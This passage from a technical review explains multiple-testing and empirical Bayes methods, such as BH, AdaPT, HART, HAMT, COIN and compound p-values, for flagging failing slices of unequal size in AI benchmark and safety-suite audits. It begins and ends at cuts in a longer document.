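In a genetic study with about 16 billion tests, Ignatiadis and Huber weighted each test by the distance between a genetic variant and the site it might affect. With a variant of BH that allows for dependent tests, the weights more than doubled the number of discoveries. The learned weight was zero at very long distances, so the method could not make discoveries there, however small the p-value. If the smallest slices in a safety suite also received zero weight, evaluators could never flag them. Evaluators who need to monitor those slices should set a minimum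 weight beforehand.

The method requires that a sound slice's size carry no information about its p-value. This is no problem if the evaluators fix the slice sizes before running the model and use exact tests, which are valid at every size. But if testers keep writing prompts for a category until the model appears to fail, the size of the slice depends on its results, which violates the requirement.

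*AdaPT* (Lei and Fithian, 2016), short for adaptive p-value thresholding, learns a separate p-value cutoff for each slice size instead of a weight. It relies on the symmetry of exact p-values, which means that a sound slice is as likely to have a p-value below 0.01 as above 0.99. The number of very high p-values can therefore be used to estimate how many of the very low ones are false alarms.

Let *R* be the number of slices with p-values at or below their cutoffs, and let *A* be the number with p-values at least as close to 1 as their cutoffs are to 0. The estimated share of false flags is (1 + *A*)/*R*. In Lei and Fithian's illustration, *R* is 11 and *A* is 4, which gives 5/11, or 45%. The analyst would then lower some cutoffs and recompute the estimate until it fell to the target.

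While choosing new cutoffs, the analyst sees each of these extreme p-values only as a pair, such as "0.01 or 0.99". Hiding which value is real prevents cheating, so the analyst can use any model or hunch to decide which sizes get a higher cutoff. Lei and Fithian prove that the FDR stays within the target for any number of independent tests. But they note that discrete p-values, which small slices have, need a random adjustment to satisfy the symmetry condition.

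Because of the added 1, AdaPT flags either no slices or at least ten when the target is 10%, and either none or at least 20 when the target is 5%. A tolerance can also reduce its power. Large slices well inside the limit have p-values close to 1, which AdaPT counts as signs of false alarms unless the cutoff for large slices is extremely low.

### When size is a poor guide

Fu and colleagues object that sorting tests by σ may produce an arbitrary or even harmful order. A large standard error doesn't generally make a real effect more or less likely. In one of their simulations, with 20,000 tests and real effects clustered around −1.5 and 2, AdaPT using σ as extra information sometimes found fewer real effects than BH, which didn't use it.

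The best cutoff can also change direction as size increases. In Fu and colleagues' main example, the z-value needed for a flag was lowest at a moderate σ and rose on either side. Simply favoring large slices would have missed that pattern. Size classes can capture it if there are enough of them, but every extra class leaves less data in each. There is also no agreed way to set the boundaries between classes. Cai and Sun chose theirs for the schools after a preliminary analysis of the data.

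Korthauer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they compared six newer FDR methods with BH and another standard procedure. Methods that used extra information had modestly higher power, and they did no worse than the standard ones even when the information was pure noise. But in their simulations, the extra information affected only how common real effects were. Slice size mainly affects how easy failures are to detect, which is the case Fu and colleagues simulated, so the favourable findings don't fully apply to slice size.

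### Whose error rate is controlled

All of these methods can keep the overall FDR at 10% while the FDR in one class is much higher. In the earlier example with ten probabilities, the single ranking flags three large and three small slices. The flagged large slices have an average probability of being sound of 3%, and the flagged small ones 16%. Cai and Sun recommend this average as an estimate of the FDR within each class.

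Ordinary BH can produce a wider gap. Suppose an audit has 200 slices of 2,500 items each and 200 slices of 100 items each. In each size group, 20 slices have a true failure rate of 7% and the other 180 are exactly at the 5% limit. The table shows the expected number of flags at a false discovery rate target of 10%, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Items per slice | Pooled BH, failing slices flagged | Pooled BH, sound slices flagged | Separate BH, failing slices flagged | Separate BH, sound slices flagged |
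|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With pooled BH, about 9% of all flags are false, as intended. The share of flags that are false is 5% for large slices but about 50% for small ones. This is because sound slices of each size produce the same number of false flags, but very few of the small failing slices can be detected. Using exact binomial tests for the small slices lowers their share of false flags only to about 45%.

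The overall FDR would mislead anyone who cares mainly about the small slices. If those slices cover minority languages, half of the failures reported for those languages could be false even though the report's overall FDR is 10%. If they cover rare harms, half of the investigations into them would be wasted, although that may be acceptable when a missed failure would be serious.

Separate control gives each class its own limit but removes most of the remaining power for small slices. In the example, the average number of small failing slices flagged falls from 1.1 to 0.2, and three out of four audits flag no small slices at all. When the procedure does flag small slices, about a third of them are sound. The FDR in the small class is still 9%, because an audit that flags no small slices counts as zero.

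Separate control can also weaken the overall guarantee. Efron shows that analysing classes separately doesn't raise the overall FDR if each class has a reasonable number of flags, but notes that this can fail when the expected numbers are very small. Suppose an evaluator runs BH with a 10% target separately for ten languages, and every slice is sound. Any flag is then false, so the overall FDR equals the chance of at least one flag, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A single pooled analysis would keep it at 10%.

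Giving small slices more weight doesn't make their flags reliable either. With weights of 1.6 for small slices and 0.4 for large ones, weighted BH would flag about 1.5 failing small slices instead of 1.1, but also about 1.6 sound ones. Collecting more items improves both power and reliability. If each small slice had 900 items instead of 100, separate BH would flag about 12 of the 20 failing ones, and about 9% of the flags on small slices would be false. That would take another 160,000 items, so evaluators may have to reserve the extra data for the languages or harms that matter most.

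## Estimating each slice's chance of being sound from its score and size

Size classes and weighted p-values account for slice size only roughly. Fu and colleagues' method, HART (heteroscedasticity-adjusted ranking and thresholding), uses each slice's standard error directly. It approximates their oracle procedure, the most powerful rule based on scores and standard errors, by estimating from the scores how common failures are and how large they tend to be.

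### How HART estimates the probabilities

Measure each score as an excess over the limit, and let *f* be the density of the score among all slices with a given σ. With π for the share of failing slices and *f*₀ for the density among sound ones, as before, the local false discovery rate is

P(sound | score, σ) = (1 − π)*f*₀/*f*.

HART assumes that every sound slice has a true failure rate exactly at the limit, so *f*₀ is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. That leaves π and *f*. Existing methods can estimate π from all the slices together. The density *f* is harder, because there may be only one slice with any particular σ, so HART borrows from slices of similar size:

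1. Estimate π.
2. For each slice, estimate the density of scores at its σ by averaging small bell curves, one centred on each slice's score. Slices with a similar σ get the most weight.
3. Use this density to calculate a first probability of being sound for each slice.
4. Estimate the density of scores among failing slices alone. This is the same kind of average, but each slice's weight also depends on its probability of failing. Add the known curve for sound slices, in the proportions given by π, and recalculate the probabilities.
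5. Repeat step 4 once with the new probabilities.

A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weights in step 2 fall as sizes diverge. Suppose it is half a percentage point and HART is estimating the density for a slice with 100 items. A slice with 119 items then gets 94% of the weight of another 100-item slice, one with 400 items gets 9%, and one with 2,500 items gets 0.2%. But the standard errors of large slices are all close to zero, so HART would hardly distinguish between slices of 2,500 and 40,000 items when it pools their scores. In an estimate for the smaller slice, the larger one still gets 81% of full weight.

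Steps 4 and 5 help because the slices that might deserve a flag have extreme scores. Few other slices have similar scores, so the estimate of *f* is least reliable there, and dividing by it magnifies the error. Building the known curve for sound slices into *f* makes the estimate steadier.

### Flagging down the ranking

Like Cai and Sun's procedure, HART then ranks the slices by their estimated probability of being sound, lowest first, and flags them in that order for as long as the average probability among the flagged slices stays at or below the target false discovery rate. The table shows five made-up slices with a target of 10%.

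| Rank | Estimated probability of being sound | Average so far | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.035 | yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.063 | yes |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.095 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.156 | no |

The four flags include an expected 0.38 false ones, or 9.5%. This figure depends on the estimated probabilities. If the true probabilities were twice as high, the expected share of false flags would be 19%, and the evaluators would have no way of noticing. Fu and colleagues prove that the estimates become accurate as the number of tests grows, so that the FDR approaches the target and the power approaches the oracle's.

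HART also detects departures from the limit in both directions. A large slice with a true failure rate of 2% would get a very low "probability of being sound", because its rate is clearly different from 5%. Evaluators can't just delete such slices from the list afterwards. If the model did unusually well on the first two slices in the table, deleting them would leave the third and fourth, whose probabilities average 0.155. Evaluators who want to flag only failures need a method whose null hypothesis covers every rate up to the limit.

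### How much power HART gains

Fu and colleagues tested HART in simulations of 20,000 tests each, repeating each setting 100 times with an FDR target of 10%. In the main simulations, 5% to 15% of the tests had a true effect of 2, and σ ranged evenly from 0 to about 4. When real effects were rare, the oracle that uses the score and σ had up to 60% more power than the oracle that uses only the z-value.

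That figure compares two rules that know the true distribution. HART had less power than the first oracle, because it must estimate the probabilities. It still had more power than the z-value oracle in every setting, and its FDR was slightly lower. It also beat BH, mostly because BH used two-sided p-values.

Some of the other simulations relaxed the assumptions. Correlations between neighbouring cases in a fifth of the data made almost no difference, but estimating σ inflated the FDR of every method that relied on the estimate, even with 200 observations per case. HART's FDR rose the least.

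The evidence from real data is weaker. Fu and colleagues compared 12,625 genes between 36 patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) whose scans showed bone lesions and 137 whose scans did not. With a target of 10%, BH selected 8 genes, a z-value method selected 25 and HART selected 122.

Fu and colleagues warn that these counts are hard to compare because the methods used different null distributions. The z-values were more spread out than theory predicts, so BH and the z-value method used a null distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. HART still used a standard deviation of 1, and they say that how to make the same adjustment for it is an open problem. A z-value of 4 has a two-sided p-value of 0.00006 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.002 if it is 1.3. They also say that an analysis with the narrower distribution would select too many genes, so HART's list may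 be longer in large part because of its null distribution.

HART selected genes at lower z-values than the other methods did when the standard error was small, and selected no genes with large standard errors. Fu and colleagues had already dropped the 453 genes with the largest standard errors because there were too few of them to estimate a density. BH would have selected none of those genes, so dropping them did no harm here. In a safety suite, the same step would drop the smallest categories before the analysis began.

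### When small slices fail more often

HART's model assumes that failures are equally common at every size, which may not hold for benchmarks with few questions on obscure subjects.

If small slices fail more often than large ones, evaluators who assume the same failure rate for both will require too much evidence to flag small slices and too little to flag large ones. Suppose an audit has equal numbers of 100-item and 2,500-item slices, and 25% of the small ones fail but only 5% of the large ones, always by 2 points. A large slice with a z-value of 3.5 then has a 0.07 probability of being sound, but evaluators who use the overall failure rate of 15% for both sizes would calculate 0.02. Such errors can push the FDR above its target.

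Bowen Gang and Trambak Banerjee address this problem in *Large-Scale Multiple Testing of Composite Null Hypotheses Under Heteroskedasticity* with a method called HAMT (heteroskedasticity-adjusted multiple testing). Unlike HART, which estimates the density of the scores, HAMT estimates the distribution of true effects that could have produced them, a calculation known as deconvolution.

HAMT starts with a grid of 50 possible true effects. At each σ, every effect has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1 and change smoothly with σ. Any such set of probabilities implies a density of scores at each σ. HAMT chooses the set whose implied densities have the smallest average squared difference from a kernel estimate like the one in HART's second step.

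Once HAMT has a distribution of true effects, it can easily handle a tolerance. The next table uses a smaller grid, with three possible failure rates, and a limit of 7%. The model has failed 13 items in a slice of 100. The last two columns describe two audits, one in which 10% of slices of this size fail and one in which 40% do.

| True failure rate | Chance of exactly 13 failures | Share of slices, first audit | Share of slices, second audit |
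|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0010 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 7% | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.0743 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

To find the probability that the slice is sound, multiply each chance by the share in that audit, then divide the sum for the first two rows by the sum for all three. The result is 0.0032/0.0106, or 30%, in the first audit and 0.0029/0.0326, or 9%, in the second. The same 13 failures are much stronger evidence when slices of that size often fail. (The table uses exact binomial chances. HAMT as published assumes that errors follow a bell curve or another known curve of fixed shape, which is a poor fit for very small slices.)

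### What happens when a method ignores the link

Gang and Banerjee compared HAMT with two methods that estimate one distribution of effects and use it for every σ. They ran 200 simulations of 10,000 cases each, with σ ranging evenly from 0.5 to 2. Each case's true effect was exactly 3σ. The null hypothesis was that the effect is at most 4, and the FDR target was 10%.

| Method | Average share of flags that were false | Power |
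|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, one distribution for every σ | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Efron's deconvolution, one distribution for every σ | 18.6% | 23.1% |
| HAMT | 1.0% | 84.5% |

The two competing methods exceeded the target and still missed most of the real effects. But in this example, σ alone determines whether there is an effect. If σ were a slice's standard error in percentage points and the reference rate were 5%, every slice with fewer than about 267 items would be failing and every larger one would be sound. The table therefore measures how well each method can learn a perfect rule about size, and there would be less to learn from size if the relationship were weaker.

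The same is true of HAMT's largest advantages elsewhere. HAMT was far ahead of all its competitors in two of Gang and Banerjee's five main simulations with one-sided nulls, and in both, an oracle could sort the cases perfectly from σ alone. When effects were unrelated to σ, most methods that estimate the probabilities performed about equally well. In three further settings of that kind, HAMT had less power than some of its rivals because it was estimating a relationship that did not exist.

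The link between standard error and true value can be weaker in real data. Gang and Banerjee studied 10,336 players of a mobile game to find those who typically played for more than 30 minutes a day. Among players with small standard errors, HAMT's estimates of typical playing time mostly fell between about 7 and 55 minutes. As standard errors grew, the estimates shifted towards about 3 to 20 minutes. A large standard error was therefore some evidence that a player was below the threshold, but the two ranges overlap, so σ alone could not show which players were above it.

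### Flagging a slice for its size

In another of Gang and Banerjee's examples, σ completely determines whether a case has an effect. Its values range evenly from 0.5 to 4, and only cases with σ above 3.65 have an effect, which is always positive. Someone who knew this could ignore the scores and flag every case above 3.65, with an FDR of zero and a power of 100%. The best rule based on z-values would have a power of 0.15%.

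With a 5% limit, σ is above 3.65 points for slices with fewer than 36 items. The oracle would flag every slice that small, even one where the model failed no items.

Much weaker patterns can have the same result. Slice J in the ten-slice example has 25 items and no failures. Suppose 90% of the slices with 25 items have a true failure rate of 10%, and the rest, which are sound, have a rate of 5%. A slice with a 10% failure rate would show no failures 7% of the time, and a sound one 28% of the time. J's clean record therefore multiplies the odds that it is sound by almost four, but those odds started at one to nine, so the probability that J is sound is only 0.30. J is flagged if the audit contains enough clearer failures to keep the average probability of being sound low among the flagged slices.

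If the pattern is real, a flag based on other slices will usually be correct, and it counts the same toward the FDR as a flag based on the slice's own failures. There is also a practical case for flagging J, because its twenty-five items are too few to show that it is sound, and when the possible harm is severe, results from similar slices may be the best warning available.

Still, the objections seem stronger to anyone who has to act on the list. An engineer who opens J's transcripts will find nothing to fix. A developer accused of failing speakers of a minority language could fairly reply that the model made no errors in that language. Slice size is also a property of the test set, and it predicts failure only because of how people collected the items. If the evaluators wrote another thousand prompts for J, the model would be unchanged, but J would no longer resemble the small slices that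 lowered its estimated chance of being sound.

As a compromise, evaluators can require some evidence from the slice itself. They first remove every slice whose observed failure rate is within the limit, then rank the rest and apply the running average. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, this keeps the FDR within the target, because each probability already takes the slice's own score into account. Removing slices after the running average has set the cutoff does not guarantee this. The slices removed for lack of evidence can go on a separate list of places to collect more items, where predictions based on size are most useful.

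Weighted BH is much less likely to produce this kind of flag. J's p-value is 1, so with a 5% target J would need a weight of at least 20 to be flagged, even if BH flagged every other slice.

### The shape of the failures

Methods that estimate these probabilities also differ in their assumptions about the size of failures. Stephens's method, ash, assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak. When that peak is at zero, small effects are more common than large ones. This is plausible for a model with many slight weaknesses and a few serious ones. It is less plausible for a model that handles most languages but cannot process certain scripts at all, because its failure rates would form two clusters.

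Assuming a single peak makes estimation easier when the assumption is true. Gang and Banerjee simulated three single-peaked distributions from Stephens's work, with effects unrelated to σ, and the two versions of ash they tried had more power than HAMT in all three. In their other simulations, where real effects did not follow a single peak, ash usually had less power. With ash, effects can also depend on σ, but only by growing in proportion to a chosen power of σ. If that power is 1, effects are proportional to the standard error, which is the assumption behind the "p-value prior".

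Seo and colleagues designed gg-Mix to work without assuming a shape for the distribution of effects. It models that distribution as a mixture of about 50 bell curves centred at different values and a further set centred at zero. It estimates the weight of each curve from the data, with a penalty that discourages underestimating the share of true nulls. This is the flexible method that stayed within the FDR target in their simulations with effects clustered around −3 and 3.

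To isolate the value of knowing the shape, Seo and colleagues gave a p-value method the true share of nulls, 80%, and found that gg-Mix still had more power. Its lead was smallest when the real effects were split evenly between clusters at −3 and 3, and it grew as more of them fell on one side. A one-sided test would give evaluators some of the same benefit without any estimation.

Seo and colleagues also applied the methods to three biological data sets, with an FDR target of 5%. The second method in the table extends ash to unknown variances.

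| Data | Tests | P-value method | Extension of ash | gg-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA methylation | 439,918 | 969 | 2,352 | 4,337 |
| Gene expression | 48,100 | 92 | 121 | 130 |
| Proteins in breast tumours | 6,763 | 93 | 313 | 419 |

The longer lists could reflect greater power or more false discoveries. Nobody knows which of these findings are real, so the simulations are better evidence. But they cover only the distributions that Seo and colleagues chose, and there is no proof yet that gg-Mix controls the FDR.

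### Standard errors that evaluators have to estimate

HART and HAMT treat each slice's standard error, σ, as known. For pass/fail items, evaluators should calculate σ from the item count and the limit, not from the observed failure rate. The observed rate would give slice J a σ of zero, and a 100-item slice with ten failures a larger σ than one with five failures (3.0 points against 2.2). A method that learns from σ would then associate a larger σ with more frequent failure, even if slice size and failure rate were unrelated.

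The problem is harder to avoid when graders rate each answer on a scale, or when evaluators reduce each cluster of related prompts to an average. The spread of the results is then unknown, and a small slice gives a poor estimate of it. Suppose a slice has five clusters and an average rating 3.5 estimated standard errors above the limit. The normal distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. The t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values, gives 0.012, more than 50 times as large.

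In Seo and colleagues' simulations, two versions of ash that used estimated standard errors, one of them based on the t-distribution, exceeded the FDR target in all but a few settings. gg-Mix first estimates how the true variances are distributed across all cases, then averages over the plausible values of σ for each case. This kept the FDR within the target even when each variance estimate had only two degrees of freedom, equivalent to three observations in the simplest case.

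Two assumptions limit the use of gg-Mix for slices. It assumes that effects are unrelated to σ, so it has the same weakness as HART when small slices fail more often. Its published model also assumes that every variance estimate has the same number of degrees of freedom, but that number varies with slice size.

Zhao and Sugasawa (2026), in *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances*, allow the variances to be unknown and to have any relationship with the effects. They write the true effect θ as the ratio of *U* = θ/σ² to *V* = 1/σ², so the effect is at most some limit *c* exactly when *U* − *cV* is zero or less. They derive formulas that describe the distribution of *U* and *V* for a given case, using only the density of the observed scores and variance estimates at and near that case's values. The formulas give the probability that the effect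 lies in any chosen null region without separately estimating the distribution of true effects.

Zhao and Sugasawa tested the method on simulations of 1,000 cases, with effects linked to variances in three ways and a tolerance of 1 on either side of zero. It generally kept the FDR below the target, and usually found more real effects than the other methods that did so. But they compared it only with BH and other fairly simple methods, so the study doesn't show whether it would beat HAMT or gg-Mix. They leave the theory of their approximation to future work.

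The approach may also handle extreme scores poorly. It estimates the density of the data directly, and Fu and colleagues found such estimates unreliable in the tails, where most flagged cases lie. Slices of unequal size would make the density harder to estimate. When Zhao and Sugasawa analysed baseball players with different numbers of seasons, they had to estimate a density in three dimensions instead of two, which takes considerably more data.

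The table compares the five methods as published.

| Method | Shape of the effects | Can effects depend on σ? | Is σ known? | Can the null include a tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART | any | not in its model | yes | no |
| ash | single peak | only through a chosen power of σ | yes, or an approximation | yes |
| HAMT | any | yes, if the change is smooth | yes | yes |
| gg-Mix | any | no | no | no |
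| Zhao and Sugasawa | any | yes | no | yes |

For pass/fail items with a tolerance, the realistic choice is between HAMT and ash. HAMT is the better candidate if failures clearly become more common or more severe as slices shrink, and ash is better if they don't and mild failures greatly outnumber severe ones. Evaluators can check for a link with size by plotting failure rates against item counts, preferably on an earlier model's results so that the choice of method doesn't depend on the data they are about to test. But all of these methods were designed for large numbers of tests, and an audit of 50 slices may have only two or three of any given size to estimate from.

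## Keeping the guarantee when there are few slices

The proofs for HART and HAMT are asymptotic, meaning they show only that the false discovery rate (FDR) approaches the target as the number of tests grows. BH has a finite-sample guarantee, which holds for any number of independent slices. An AI evaluation may have only 20 to 300 slices, and an asymptotic proof doesn't bound how far the FDR can exceed the target at that size.

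### How estimation errors become false flags

Suppose an audit has 50 slices and five of them are failing. A method like HART has to use those five to estimate how common failures are and how large they tend to be, without knowing which five they are.

Even the share of failing slices is hard to estimate. Storey's method estimates the number of sound slices as twice the number of p-values above 0.5. If 45 of 50 slices are sound, chance alone gives this estimate a standard deviation of 6.7, so the estimated share of failing slices has a typical error of about 13 percentage points around the true 10%. With 5,000 slices and the same true share, the error would be 1.3 points. An estimate of 30% would be unremarkable with 50 slices, and in the earlier example, using 30% instead of 10% lowered a doubtful slice's probability of being sound from 0.36 to 0.13.

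The density of z-values, which HART builds from small bell curves centred on each slice's z-value, is even harder to estimate from few slices. Suppose one of 50 equal-sized slices is sound but happens to have a z-value of 3. Sound slices should contribute about 0.004 to the density at that point, but with a bandwidth of half a standard error, the slice's own bell curve adds 0.016. HART's first estimate of the probability that this slice is sound is then at most 0.004/0.016, or 0.25, whatever the other slices' z-values are. With 5,000 slices, the slice's own curve would add only 0.00016.

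Fu and colleagues avoid this by leaving each case out when they estimate the density at its own score. In a small audit, that creates the opposite problem, because a real failure whose score is far from all the others will look sound.

*Conformalized Method for Empirical Bayes Normal Mean Inference Problem with Heteroscedastic Variance* (Seo and Lim, 2026) describes a trade-off that more careful modelling can't remove. A simple model of the effects may have the wrong shape, while a flexible one is harder to estimate. Either problem can push the FDR above its target, and 50 slices provide little data for telling which one is present.

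### What to use instead

Fu and colleagues recommend BH for several hundred tests or fewer. They also suggest Joshua Habiger's weighted p-value method, whose weights can depend on σ, but warn that these weights are hard to compute because they require estimates of several unknown quantities. For a small audit, weights that the evaluators fix in advance are easier to defend.

Efron similarly considers a fully separate analysis too ambitious for a class within a larger analysis if the class has fewer than a few hundred cases. His remedy is to adjust the pooled rate, as he did for a class of 82 brain locations out of 15,443. This requires a large collection to borrow information from, which an audit with only 82 slices in total doesn't have.

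Some newer methods still use a model of the failures, but only to rank the slices. They set the cutoff in a way that doesn't depend on the model being right, so a bad model should reduce power without producing extra false flags.

### Comparing each slice with a simulated sound one

Seo and Lim's method, COIN, gives every case a simulated counterpart for which the null hypothesis is true. It works as follows:

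1. Fit a working model on separate data. The model turns any score and variance estimate into a measure of suspicion.
2. For each case, simulate a score that a sound case with the same variance estimate might have produced.
3. Calculate the suspicion for the real score and for the simulated one.
4. Choose a cutoff. Let *R* be the number of cases whose real score passes it and is more suspicious than the simulated one, and let *A* be the number for which the simulated score passes and is more suspicious.
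5. Use the loosest cutoff for which (1 + *A*)/*R* is at most the target, and flag the *R* cases.

If 30 real scores and two simulated ones come out ahead, the estimated false share is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%. AdaPT uses the same formula but counts p-values near 1 instead of simulated scores.

The guarantee holds because a sound case's real and simulated scores are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to look worse, however inaccurate the working model is. The number of cases whose simulated score looks worse therefore indicates how many sound cases are among those whose real score looks worse.

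In Seo and Lim's setting the symmetry is only approximate, because they don't know each case's true variance. They estimate how variances are distributed and simulate from that estimate. Their guarantee holds in finite samples if the distribution of variances is known, but only asymptotically if it isn't. With *m* cases in the training data, the error in the FDR is of the order of ((log *m*)⁵/*m*)^(1/4), multiplied by an unknown constant. That expression is 2.1 for 200 cases and still 1.5 for 20,000. Since an FDR can't exceed 1, the theorem is almost uninformative for audits of realistic size, and the evidence for COIN has to come from simulations.

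Those simulations are encouraging, but they are large, with 20,000 tests each. Each test compared two groups of ten subjects. Between 10% and 50% of the tests had real effects, and the FDR target was 10%. Seo and Lim ran 75 settings, 200 times each. In the 30 settings where effects grew with σ, gg-Mix and two methods that assume a single peak often exceeded the target, because all three assume effects are unrelated to σ. COIN stayed within the target in every setting. gg-Mix had the most power when its assumptions were true.

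This protection led to fewer discoveries in real data. At a 5% target, COIN selected 918 DNA methylation sites, compared with 4,340 for gg-Mix, and 185 breast tumour proteins, compared with 420. In the gene expression data, gg-Mix selected 130 genes at the 5% target, while COIN selected none at 5% or 10%, although there were about 48,000 genes to test.

### Why five folds need fifty flags

COIN needs training data that are independent of the cases it tests. Without an outside data set, Seo and Lim recommend splitting the cases into five folds and fitting the model for each fold on the other four. They then combine the folds by using e-values, which average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. (COIN's statistics have this property only approximately.)

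The combination step is a serious obstacle for small audits. With *m* slices, a winning slice's e-value is the size of its fold, *m*/5, divided by one plus the number of simulated winners in that fold, so it is at most *m*/5. To flag *k* slices at a target of α, the e-value version of BH requires each of them to have an e-value of at least *m*/(*k*α). So *k* must be at least 5/α, which is 50 slices at a 10% target and 100 at 5%.

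Seo and Lim soften this by dividing all the e-values by one random number between 0 and 1. An audit with ten clear winners and no simulated ones would then have a 20% chance of flagging all ten, and would otherwise flag none. Few evaluators would want to give a developer a list of failures that depends on a random draw.

### Known variances make the symmetry exact

Pass/fail slices avoid the main difficulty because the number of failures in a sound slice at the limit has a known distribution, which depends only on the limit and the number of items. To simulate a counterpart for slice F, evaluators can draw the number of failures in 100 items with a failure rate of 5%. They don't have to estimate a variance, and the real and simulated counts are exactly interchangeable if F's true failure rate is 5%.

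If F's true rate is below 5%, its real count will tend to be lower than the simulated one, so a false flag is less likely. This holds only if the working model treats more failures as more suspicious. HART's own probabilities don't qualify, because they also single out slices with unusually few failures. Small slices will often tie with their simulated counterparts, and the evaluators should break those ties at random.

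This use of known null distributions fits a broader framework that Zhao and Sun proposed in *A conformalized empirical Bayes method for multiple testing with side information* (2025), with slice size as the side information. According to Seo and Lim, the framework controls the FDR in finite samples however inaccurate the working model is, provided that the counterparts are interchangeable with the real data of sound cases. They note that researchers often can't tell whether this condition holds. It generally fails in their own problem, where the variances are unknown, but it holds for independent pass/fail items.

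Training data are still a problem. Results from an earlier model could be used if they came from different items, but not if they came from the same items, because an unusually hard set of items would lower both models' scores. As with AdaPT, the audit flags either no slices or at least ten at a 10% target. In an audit of 200 slices with 20 failures, the method could normally report failures only if at least half of them were clear.

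### Pooling the reference distribution

In *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026) start from a different problem, that each case has only a few measurements. In a slice with six graded prompts, for example, the spread of the grades can't be estimated reliably from that slice alone, and an ordinary t-test has little power.

Geneticists usually handle this with a moderated t-statistic, which replaces each case's variance estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a typical variance across all cases. Its usual p-values are correct only if the true variances follow an assumed distribution. Ignatiadis and Roquain keep the statistic but replace the assumption with a comparison against altered copies of the data.

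If a case is sound and its errors are symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of any measurement gives equally likely data. With six measurements there are 64 combinations of signs, or 32 distinct ones for a two-sided test. A test on a single case therefore can't give a p-value below 1/32, which is too large for BH in most audits. Ignatiadis and Roquain instead compare each case's statistic with the sign-flipped statistics of all the cases. With 286 cases, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/(286 × 32), or about 0.0001.

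The resulting numbers are called compound p-values. They only have to be valid in total, whereas ordinary p-values have to be valid for each sound case. Valid in total means that the probabilities of a value of at most *t*, summed over all the sound cases, come to no more than *nt*, where *n* is the number of cases. The probability can therefore exceed *t* for a few cases if it is low enough for the others.

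This weaker condition loosens the limit on the FDR. Ignatiadis and Roquain show that running BH on their p-values keeps the FDR below 1.93 times the target for any number of cases. They get the factor of 1.93 from a theorem by Barber and Samworth. A modified version of the p-values lowers the limit to the target itself. All of these guarantees require independent cases and the assumed symmetry, but they hold even if the model of the variances is wrong.

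Ignatiadis and Roquain simulated 5,000 cases with 3 to 13 measurements each, 500 times per setting. The FDR target was 10%, and usually 2.5% of the cases had real effects. Sign flips kept the FDR within the target whether or not the errors followed a bell curve. Random rotations had more power when the errors did follow a bell curve, but they require a stronger assumption than symmetry. When the errors were spread evenly over a range, the FDR with rotations rose to about 16%. At a 10% target, sign flips can't flag anything with fewer than five measurements per case.

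One of their applications, close in size to an AI evaluation, compares the levels of 286 protein forms in treated and untreated pancreatic tissue from the same six donors. At a 10% target, t-tests with BH found no differences, while compound p-values found one, with either sign flips or rotations. A third procedure, Selective SeqStep+, compares each case with a single sign-flipped copy. Of the ten ways to choose the signs, nine gave no discoveries and one gave 24. Borrowing information helps mostly when there are many cases to borrow from. In a study of 439,918 methylation sites, rotations raised the number of discoveries in one comparison from 4 to 3,033.

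### Compound p-values for failure counts

Sign flips don't suit pass/fail results because the errors of a sound slice are far from symmetric. With a limit of 5%, a failure lies 95 points above the limit and a pass lies 5 points below it. The method suits graded answers better. Its published form uses the same number of measurements for every case.

The idea of a compound p-value does transfer, because the null distribution of a failure count is known. Ignatiadis and Roquain describe a general version for such cases. The evaluators can choose any score in advance. To test a slice, they calculate, for each slice in the audit, the chance that a sound slice of that size would score at least as high as the slice being tested. The compound p-value is the average of these chances. If the score is the ordinary p-value, with smaller values counting as higher scores, this is Heyse's method for discrete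 tests. The factor of 1.93 therefore also limits how far Heyse's method can exceed its target.

The score can also come from a working model. Suppose the evaluators care mainly about failure rates near 10%, and score each slice by how many times more likely its failure count is at a rate of 10% than at 5%. In the ten-slice example, F scores 7.9 and H scores 5.1. The other slices score below 1, including A, whose observed failure rate of 5.8% is much closer to 5% than to 10%. The table shows the chance that a sound slice of each size, with a true failure rate of 5%, would match those two scores.

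| Items | Number of slices | Chance of scoring at least 7.9 (F) | Chance of scoring at least 5.1 (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 900 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 or more | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Average over all ten slices | | 0.9% | 1.7% |

With a 10% target, the first two BH cutoffs are 1% and 2%, so the procedure flags only F and H. Ordinary BH at the same target would also flag A, B, C and D. The working model has moved the list towards severe failures without estimating anything from the ten slices. However, the guaranteed limit on the FDR is 19.3%. Evaluators who want a guaranteed limit of 10% could run BH at 10%/1.93, or 5.2%, but that would flag neither F nor H.

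The next table compares these options.

| Method | Guarantee | Fewest slices it can flag at a 10% target | Suitable for pass/fail counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH with exact p-values | finite-sample | 1 | yes |
| HART and HAMT | asymptotic | 1 | only for larger slices |
| COIN with five folds | asymptotic | 50, unless a random draw lowers it | not as published |
| Simulated counterparts with a known null distribution | finite-sample | 10 | yes, with separate training data |
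| Compound p-values with a known null distribution | finite-sample, at up to 1.93 times the target | 1 | yes |
| Moderated t-statistics with sign flips | finite-sample, at up to 1.93 times the target | 1 | no, but suitable for graded answers |

No fixed number of slices makes the asymptotic methods safe. The simulations that support them mostly use 5,000 to 20,000 tests, and the advice is to prefer p-values when there are several hundred tests or fewer. For most benchmarks and safety suites, the realistic choices are BH and its weighted or discrete versions.

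### How many items a slice needs

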